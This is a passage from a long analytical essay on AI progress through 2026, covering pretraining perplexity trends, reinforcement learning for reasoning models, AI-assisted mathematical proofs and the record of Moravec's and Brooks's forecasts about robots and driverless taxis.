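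Most of the first line's fall before 2026 came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training stages and reasoning.

GPT-4.5 is the exception to the flat stretch in OpenAI's series. It scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, so its pretraining was well ahead of that of the models that came just before and after it. The larger training run produced a clearly better predictor. OpenAI then went back to cheaper base models, so the flat stretch partly reflects which models it chose to sell.

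Marcus was therefore right that pretraining at OpenAI produced little improvement between 2023 and 2025, at least in the models most people used, but if he meant that pretraining had reached a limit, he was wrong, because the steepest part of the fall came afterwards.

### Limits of the test set

The test set consists of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. Because the code is private, it is unlikely to appear on the web pages that models learn from. But OpenAI admits that the set is small, according to thezvi. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

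The test set also contains only code, so if OpenAI raised the share of code in its training data, log-perplexity on this set could fall without a similar improvement in anything else. The values can't be compared with the roughly 1.9 that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives for Chinchilla, because code is more predictable than general text.

OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also distort the early part of the curve. Thezvi reports a concern that the series may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 4% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the full code equally well would have a log-perplexity, or average error per token, about 4% higher, rising from 0.91 to 0.95. That increase is far larger than the measured difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the two models may be further apart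 than they look. The steep fall in 2026 would need another explanation, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI noticed the link between 0.76 and new mathematics afterwards.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's pretraining curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls this kind of error an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he also noted that each company uses its own code, so nobody can compare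 their values directly.

Kaplan's best example is a group of OpenAI models with nearly the same log-perplexity. On Anthropic's internal index of ability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 scores 149. A limit on pretraining error alone would have allowed all three models, and Kaplan fears that such a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. For the pacing claim, his example means that a flat pretraining curve is not evidence that ability has stopped improving.

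### What caused the acceleration

More training compute, better algorithms, better data and research by AI systems could all have made log-perplexity fall faster in 2026. The hardware-first view gains the most support if compute was the cause. Cotra and colleagues discuss what additional data would help interpret the acceleration, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP in place of dates.

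Without that plot, people can only estimate how much effective compute the improvement took. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain over a reference method, so it counts a better algorithm as extra hardware. If avoidable error on OpenAI's code shrinks with effective compute at the rate Hoffmann and colleagues found for general text, the increase needed to go from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 depends on how much of the error no model could avoid. Nobody knows how much that is for this code.

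| Unavoidable part of the error | Increase in effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold |
| 0.3 | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 19-fold |
| 0.6 | 74-fold |

The compute requirement rises steeply if the unavoidable part is even larger. But at the historical growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, 4.1-fold a year, training compute grows about 70-fold in three years. That is roughly enough for every row of the table, even without better algorithms or data. Log-perplexity fell by less than 0.05 a year on average over the more than three years between GPT-4 and the models at 0.76. Ordinary growth in compute could therefore explain the size of the improvement. The timing is harder to explain, because log-perplexity fell little for most of that period and then fell sharply in 2026.

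gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while it went on acquiring machines and its researchers went on finding improvements. Around March 2026 it solved the problem with a model code-named Spud, which its co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It could then apply the stored-up improvements and the unused compute in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

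GPT-4.5 fits this account only partly. It was a large run that did lower the error, but it was too expensive to become OpenAI's standard model. If gw is right, OpenAI had more computing power between 2024 and early 2026 than it knew how to use, so hardware was not what held back its pretraining. Moravec had allowed for such bottlenecks in his reply to Hanson. The later catch-up still depended on having the hardware, so the episode suggests that engineering determined when the improvement came and compute determined much of its size.

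If this explanation is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog, after which log-perplexity should fall only as fast as new compute and new ideas allow. Other companies' curves provide another test, because the dates at which they bend can be compared with OpenAI's even though their levels cannot. A company that never had OpenAI's difficulties should not have the same bend in early 2026.

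Others give more of the credit to better methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted by thezvi, thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Such gains can come from algorithms or from data. In experiments up to 2025, Patel and Han attributed more than three times as large a gain to data as to model design, but they warn that this may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its text carefully, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering can hurt a large model by forcing it to repeat the same text many times. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which leading companies use widely, so we can't tell from their results whether synthetic data got OpenAI past the data shortage that Sutskever described.

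AI systems may also have sped up the research. In a separate assessment of Anthropic, published earlier in November 2026, METR attributed most of a recent speed-up at the company to AI helping with research. The writer nostalgebraist doubts this in a late-2026 entry of *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). By his reading of public data, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies might simply have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times.

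That alternative can't directly explain OpenAI's new series, because log-perplexity measures the models before reinforcement learning. AI may therefore have helped with pretraining research. The search for better training data is a good candidate, since a program can try one selection of text after another and measure the result. But Pachocki says only that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This suggests that AI systems were not yet making such discoveries on a large scale in 2026.

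## Reasoning models: reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models barely fell between 2023 and 2025, while the models became far better at mathematics and programming. Much of that improvement came from reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI presented the first of them, o1, in September 2024. According to thezvi's *o3 oh my*, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

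### How developers train a reasoning model

Developers start with a pretrained language model and problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition questions with a known numerical answer. The model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. The checker scores each attempt, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable.

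Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a common rule for the size of the adjustment:

advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the problem

The model tries each problem 16 times. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 0.94, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model already solves some of the time.

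In this basic form, the checker grades only the final answer, so the model gets no feedback on individual steps. Habits such as rechecking a sum or abandoning a hopeless approach become more common because attempts that contain them succeed more often.

### Ways to spend computation on an answer

A transformer does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it produces. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a one-token answer, it uses about 10,000 times as much compute as it would by answering immediately, and it can build on its intermediate results.

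A developer can also let the model try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
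| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Training and repeated attempts can thus replace each other. Reinforcement learning that raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 10% reduces the expected number of attempts needed by about 99%. This assumes independent attempts, but real ones are less independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it every time.

The system also has to pick out the right attempt. Without a checker, a common method is to take the most frequent answer. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 20% give the most popular wrong one, the most frequent answer will almost always be right given enough attempts. On a harder problem, where only 10% are right and 20% agree on the same wrong answer, more attempts make this method almost certain to fail. A reliable checker would find the right answer in both cases.

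A checker can save even more computation if it works on single steps. Suppose a proof needs five steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Only one complete attempt in 32 succeeds, so the model writes 160 steps on average to get a proof. If a checker rejects each wrong step immediately, the model needs only about ten. In practice, a step can be valid and still not help complete the proof, so this kind of search also needs some way to judge unfinished proofs, as a chess program judges positions.

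### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and o3

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, plotted the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, the compute used for answering. In both cases, the score rose by a fairly steady amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders could not work out how much compute each gain required. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts.

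In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method, which applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME during this training. Its answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek had not asked for this, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples, and it scored 79.8%. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual steps and an AlphaZero-style tree search. It abandoned both because text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and because it could not train a model to evaluate unfinished reasoning well enough.

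Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain it. Two thousand GPUs could do that in about two days. This counts against the hardware-first view, because a well-funded laboratory could have afforded it years earlier. Laboratories lacked a method that worked, as McCarthy would have expected. But the method also needed a pretrained model that could already solve some problems, and training such models had taken a great deal of compute.

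For o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) increased both the training compute for reinforcement learning and the reasoning at answer time by another factor of ten, and still found clear gains. o3 scored 87.7% on the GPQA science questions, compared with 78% for o1, and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4.5. It also did better than o1 at the same cost and response time, so longer answers cannot explain all of the improvement.

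Reinforcement learning compute could grow this fast because it started so small. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so a developer starting from that ratio could increase it about 27-fold before it equaled pretraining. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may have been a one-time gain from moving compute into a stage of training that had received little.

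### Similar pretraining, different ability

Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models also includes GPT-4.5, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index of ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, less than half of o3's 22-point gain. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140. The table doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra inference-time compute that reasoning models use, and GPT-4.5 also went through training stages after pretraining.

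Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how quickly reasoning models that anyone can download improved when compared at the same pretraining error. Their scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this estimate is right, roughly half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models.

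Pachocki's view that other techniques mostly harness what pretraining has produced is compatible with this conclusion, although it sounds like the opposite. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that the model already achieves occasionally. Better pretraining makes those successes more common, and reinforcement learning then makes them routine.

### How reinforcement learning scales

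For pretraining, developers had scaling laws that predicted the outcome of a large run from small ones. Khatri and colleagues looked for an equivalent in reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured the share of attempts that solved held-out mathematics problems, and fitted

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub> / *C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

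*R*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate at the start, *C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and *A* is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. At *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the model has made half of the possible gain. *B* sets how steeply the success rate rises. If *B* is 1, four times *C*<sub>mid</sub> gives 80% of the gain and nine times gives 90%.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling for their best recipe was only 0.61.

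The program that generated the attempts and the program that adjusted the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Correcting this seemingly minor mismatch by using more precise numbers in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted curves, no amount of compute would have taken the uncorrected version that far. By contrast, many popular refinements, such as presenting the problems in a particular order, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Kaplan and colleagues had found that details of a network's shape hardly mattered in pretraining. Details mattered much more in the early recipes for reinforcement learning, so compute alone predicted the result less well.

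A larger pretrained model also helped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, notes that a much larger Llama 4 model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The ceiling is therefore specific to the model and the set of problems. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 53,000 or so problems, and they did not establish that reinforcement learning in general levels off at that point. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) addresses the follow-up question of how best to scale the compute used to generate attempts.

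Khatri and colleagues list "Embracing the Bitter Lesson" among their principles because some methods that performed best at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. This principle resembles Sutton's advice to choose methods that scale, but the results are weak evidence for the method claim, because the competing recipes differed in their training procedures and not noticeably in how much knowledge of mathematics they contained.

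### Checking compared with imitation

A developer could instead train a model without a checker, by having it imitate good reasoning written by people or by a stronger model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with training that uses a checker, given a fixed amount of training data. A model earned one point for each token left in its budget when it reached the right answer, which rewarded both correctness and speed.

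With *n* training examples and a budget of *H* tokens, they proved that imitation can fall short of the best achievable score by on the order of *H*/√*n*, while learning from scores falls short by at most about *H*/*n*. If the data grow in proportion to the budget, the shortfall from imitation grows as √*H* and the shortfall from learning from scores stays constant. Ignoring constant factors, raising the budget from 10,000 tokens to a million raises the imitation shortfall from 100 to 1,000, while the other stays at 1. The advantage of learning from scores therefore grows as developers use more tokens at answer time.

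The proof assumes that the pretrained model already finds correct solutions of varied lengths and has a reasonable chance of beating its own average. If good solutions vary a lot, a model trained by imitation needs many examples to learn which features to copy, while scores show directly which attempts did better. Setlur and colleagues found that the models they examined met both conditions. They then compared S1, which was trained by imitation, with a simple method that generates many attempts and uses verification to choose one, and the simple method did better across a range of compute budgets.

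When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, the model reached 47% on AIME. A model of the same size trained to imitate R1's reasoning reached 73%. Imitation can therefore be the better choice for a weak model with a limited budget. But the reasoning it copied came from reinforcement learning, so the smaller model still benefited from a larger run.

### The mathematics of 2026

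In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point, but notes that Olympiad problems have known answers, so solving them did not show that AI could do research. Within about a year, AI was also solving research problems.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. People and the model then wrote up the arguments together, before the model translated them into a formal language that a computer can check.

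On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Each result took on average three hours of the compute behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per fully solved problem.

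Some of the hardest results needed more computation. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more than three hours of compute.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, followed with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, using internal Claude models. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the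 argument. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified every step with several proof checkers the next day.

The length of the proof gives a rough idea of the compute used. At ten tokens a line, writing it out once would take 170 million tokens, at least eight times the average for OpenAI's October results. Searching for the argument took additional compute.

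*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. By December, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count therefore doesn't support the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, a task where trying many candidates helps most.

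It is harder to say how much of this came from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's pretraining had also improved sharply in 2026. The results don't simply track training compute either. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, many of them far less. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5, which solved about a third of the AIME problems, are around twice that limit. McCandlish's figure is evidence against the pacing claim if that claim is only about the size of each training run. The figure excludes the compute used for experiments and for answering, and it doesn't cover the internal models behind the Riemann proof.

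### How far reasoning models support the method claim

The Olympiad is a fairly direct test of the narrow version of the method claim, which counts only the knowledge that designers build in. In 2024, DeepMind solved four of the six problems with AlphaProof, which worked in Lean, and a separate program designed for geometry. A year later, language models writing in ordinary prose solved five, without a special component for geometry. The problems change every year and the newer models had other advantages, but the more general method did better than the more specialised one, as Sutton would predict. The training procedure is also nearly the same for mathematics and programming. Designers supply problems and a way to score the answers, and the model develops ways to solve them through search and learning.

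People still choose the problems, write the tests and decide what counts as a right answer. A defender of Sutton can reply that AlphaZero's designers also had to supply the rules and the definition of winning, and that a test doesn't specify how to pass it. That is a good defense of the narrow version. But one set of chess rules allows an unlimited number of games, while a collection of 53,000 problems eventually runs out. A model trained this way would only partly meet the standard implied by Javed's question about engineers on vacation, because it can produce new attempts indefinitely but still depends on people for new problems and checkers.

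Pretraining is the obstacle for the wide version, which also counts knowledge learned from people. AlphaZero can start learning from random weights because even random games end with a result, but a language model with random weights almost never writes a valid proof. If a proof takes 50 tokens and the model picks each at random from 100,000, the chance of producing that particular proof is 1 in 10<sup>250</sup>. Training on human text first raises the chance of a valid proof enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

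The 2026 proofs also draw on specific human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his, and two papers that relied on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He still called the solutions "deeply creative", and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), writes of "clever new ideas" in the papers. Mathematicians also build on one another's tricks, so Sauer's observation does not make the results less original. The models did, however, go beyond human knowledge by starting from it, an approach Patel had suggested to Sutton could work. Nobody has shown that a system trained without human mathematics could do the same.

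### Marcus on symbolic tools

Marcus counts both proof checkers and the code that o3 could write and run as symbolic components, so he can credit the mathematical results to hybrid systems too.

Tools do improve scores. With a Python interpreter, o3 scored 98.4% on AIME 2025, and the smaller o4-mini scored 99.5%. OpenAI warned against comparing these figures with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam much easier. But o1 had already scored 74% on AIME problems by reasoning in text alone, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. And o3 learned when to use its tools partly through reinforcement learning.

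The proof checker Lean can't have been indispensable for finding the August and October proofs, because OpenAI's model found its August arguments before it formalised them, and only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. Similar checkers may, however, have scored attempts during training. A checker also differs from the innate structure that Marcus had asked for in 2018, because its rules for valid inference apply to all of mathematics and don't specify how to find a proof. Lean's standard library, by contrast, contains definitions and theorems that people have added. The formal statement of OpenAI's result on the zeta function, for example, takes only nine lines because the library already defines that function.

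The Riemann proof supports Marcus's view better. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can trust the result only because Lean, a symbolic program, checked it. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean confirms that each step follows from the ones before, but people still have to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one they meant to prove.

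## Robots: Moravec's forecast against the record

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A few months earlier, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks could not name a robot that reliably helps an old person out of bed, even in a laboratory demonstration. Moravec had expected machines to master both mathematical and physical tasks once affordable computers matched the brain. To test whether that much computing power is enough, we need to know how much he thought the brain had, when that much became affordable, and what robots have done since.

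### From the retina to the brain

Moravec did not count what the brain's cells do. He chose a piece of nerve tissue whose output scientists understand, the retina at the back of the eye, and worked out how much computing a robot needs to produce the same output. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Moravec therefore multiplied

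100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

This comes to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, too few to simulate a neuron in detail. Moravec had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do, so his hardware estimate already depends on good software.

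Moravec's ratio of 100,000 between the sizes of the brain and the retina is doubtful. He gave the retina an area of less than a square centimetre, but it lines most of the back of an eyeball more than two centimetres across, so its area is about ten square centimetres. If we keep his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and his method gives 3 million MIPS.

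In the commentary that Hanson opened, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a poor sample of the brain because it is flat, regular and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He also wanted to compare numbers of neurons instead of volumes. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too low. This was a mistake, because the neuron ratio is smaller than Moravec's volume ratio and so lowers the estimate, to 1 to 10 million MIPS. Only Sandberg's separate count of signals in the cortex gave a higher estimate than Moravec's, 10 billion MIPS.

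Moravec replied that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so evolution should maximise computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He admitted that the retina might be untypical. Because it has to be thin and transparent, it may have evolved to fit in more computation than other neural tissue, or it may have been unable to evolve better designs. He rejected counts of signals because the result of a computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it".

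The estimates in this exchange range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec assumed, it takes about 13 years to grow from the lowest estimate to the highest.

### Machines, prices and dates

Moravec twice raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. In his 2004 retrospective, he explained that the second increase came from switching from neuron counts to volume. The table gives his main hardware forecasts.

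| Forecast made in | Operations a second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | A supercomputer | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
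| 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | A $1,000 home computer | In the 2020s |

Moravec's 1988 forecasts come from his book *Mind Children*, and later accounts of them differ. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled predicting humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years. The 2004 retrospective also gives a price of $10,000, with a date of about 2020 or 2030. The book's passage on hardware predicts that a $1,000 computer would reach that level by 2030, so Moravec later remembered his forecast as more cautious than it was.

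Moravec expected humanlike hardware to arrive before humanlike ability. *Mind Children* described robots half a century away that would reason far better than people but perceive and move only about as well. In 1998 he laid out four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting a decade. The first would have a lizard's sense of space, the second a mouse's adaptability, the third a monkey's imagination and the fourth human reasoning. His article *Rise of the Robots* predicted that by 2010 lizard-like robots could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, and that by 2040 robots would have human intellectual abilities.

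Moravec's "soon after" therefore meant ten to twenty years, and his final deadline has not passed, though his earlier ones have. He expected small vacuuming robots by 2005, which arrived on time. Brooks says a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But in mid-2026 Brooks had seen no plausible demonstration of a robot that could carry a package from a van into a house, a chore Moravec had assigned to the lizard generation.

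### What 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second cost

The hardware forecasts did much better. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. This met the first 1988 forecast several years early and at well below the forecast price. In 2017 the chip company Nvidia began selling a $699 graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, with a peak speed of about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP a second. Its RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, reaches about 10<sup>14</sup>. That price is roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, though it doesn't include the rest of the computer the card needs.

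Whether this fulfils the 1998 forecast depends on how we convert MIPS into FLOP. An instruction can be a multiplication, but it can also fetch a number from memory, compare two numbers or jump to another part of the program. A single instruction on a modern chip can also perform many multiplications at once. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, used a rule that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had fitted to past computers,

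MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS<sup>0.89</sup>

where MFLOPS means millions of FLOP per second. It turns 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP a second. A card with that speed, Nvidia's RTX 5070, cost $549 at its launch in 2025.

But a graphics card reaches its peak speed only on large tables of numbers. The retina calculation fits that pattern because it repeats one small operation at a million points, but Moravec's MIPS figures came from tests of ordinary mixed programs. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at five billion cycles a second, does 320,000 MIPS, less than a three-hundredth of his figure for the brain. Moravec himself noticed that progress had slowed. Grace quotes him writing in 2009 that home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS and would need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap.

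Memory is even further behind. Moravec assigned one byte to each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 million megabytes in total. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about a three-thousandth of that. At $3 a gigabyte, the full amount would cost $300,000. A defender of the sufficiency claim could therefore say that brain-equivalent home computers have not arrived.

This defence is weaker for the companies and laboratories doing the research, because they aren't limited to home computers. Grace calculated that in 2015 anyone could rent as much computing power as Moravec attributed to the brain for about $3 an hour. If he was right about the brain, and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". She also questioned his $1,000 threshold, because a machine that could replace a person paid $50 an hour for three years would be worth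 about a million dollars, and so should have made economic sense more than a decade before his date.

Higher estimates of the brain's computing power would move Moravec's date later. Grace lists Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP a second, and figures from Sandberg and Bostrom between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> for simulating the brain at increasing levels of detail. But Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are for copying a brain, while Moravec wanted only to match its performance.

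### Driverless taxis

Machines have come further in driving than in any other physical skill. In the 1990s robots drove across the United States on about 100 MIPS, with people on board. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. It served five US cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service area within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

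This is faster than Brooks expected. In 2018 he predicted that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one by the start of 2025. But he says it isn't what companies had promised, because people still help the cars remotely. He wrote that people believed this happened every few miles.

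State data now give a better figure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles of driving in California between July and September, or one every 206 miles. That is about four stops per hundred rides. The count may leave out advice that a car received while moving, but Waymo's cars clearly drive themselves nearly all the time. In September they completed 1.53 million rides in the state, 50% more than a year earlier.

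Waymo's cars still sometimes need human help when something unusual happens. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person, and there were so many requests at once that waiting cars blocked the streets. Brooks describes standing in the road to turn back a Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a lorry with an overhanging load. In 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months after safety incidents.

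Driverless taxis fit one part of Moravec's view, his argument in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that useful robots would not need the computing power of a whole human brain. Driving is also an unusually easy physical task to automate. As Brooks points out, a car has three main controls, for steering, power and braking, while a humanoid robot has around 80 joints. A car should not touch the objects around it, so cameras and other distance sensors can supply most of the information it needs.

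### Brooks on dexterity

Robot hands, which have to touch things, have improved much more slowly. In his 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks argued that companies building humanoid robots were collecting the wrong data and training the robots to do the wrong thing. Two of these companies, Figure and Tesla, had announced that they would teach manipulation largely from video of people using their hands.

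Video doesn't record touch. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she still lit the match, but she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Feeling in the fingertips therefore isn't strictly necessary, though she could still feel the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. People have no established way to record touch and play it back, so there is no archive of it comparable to the world's text, photographs and sound recordings.

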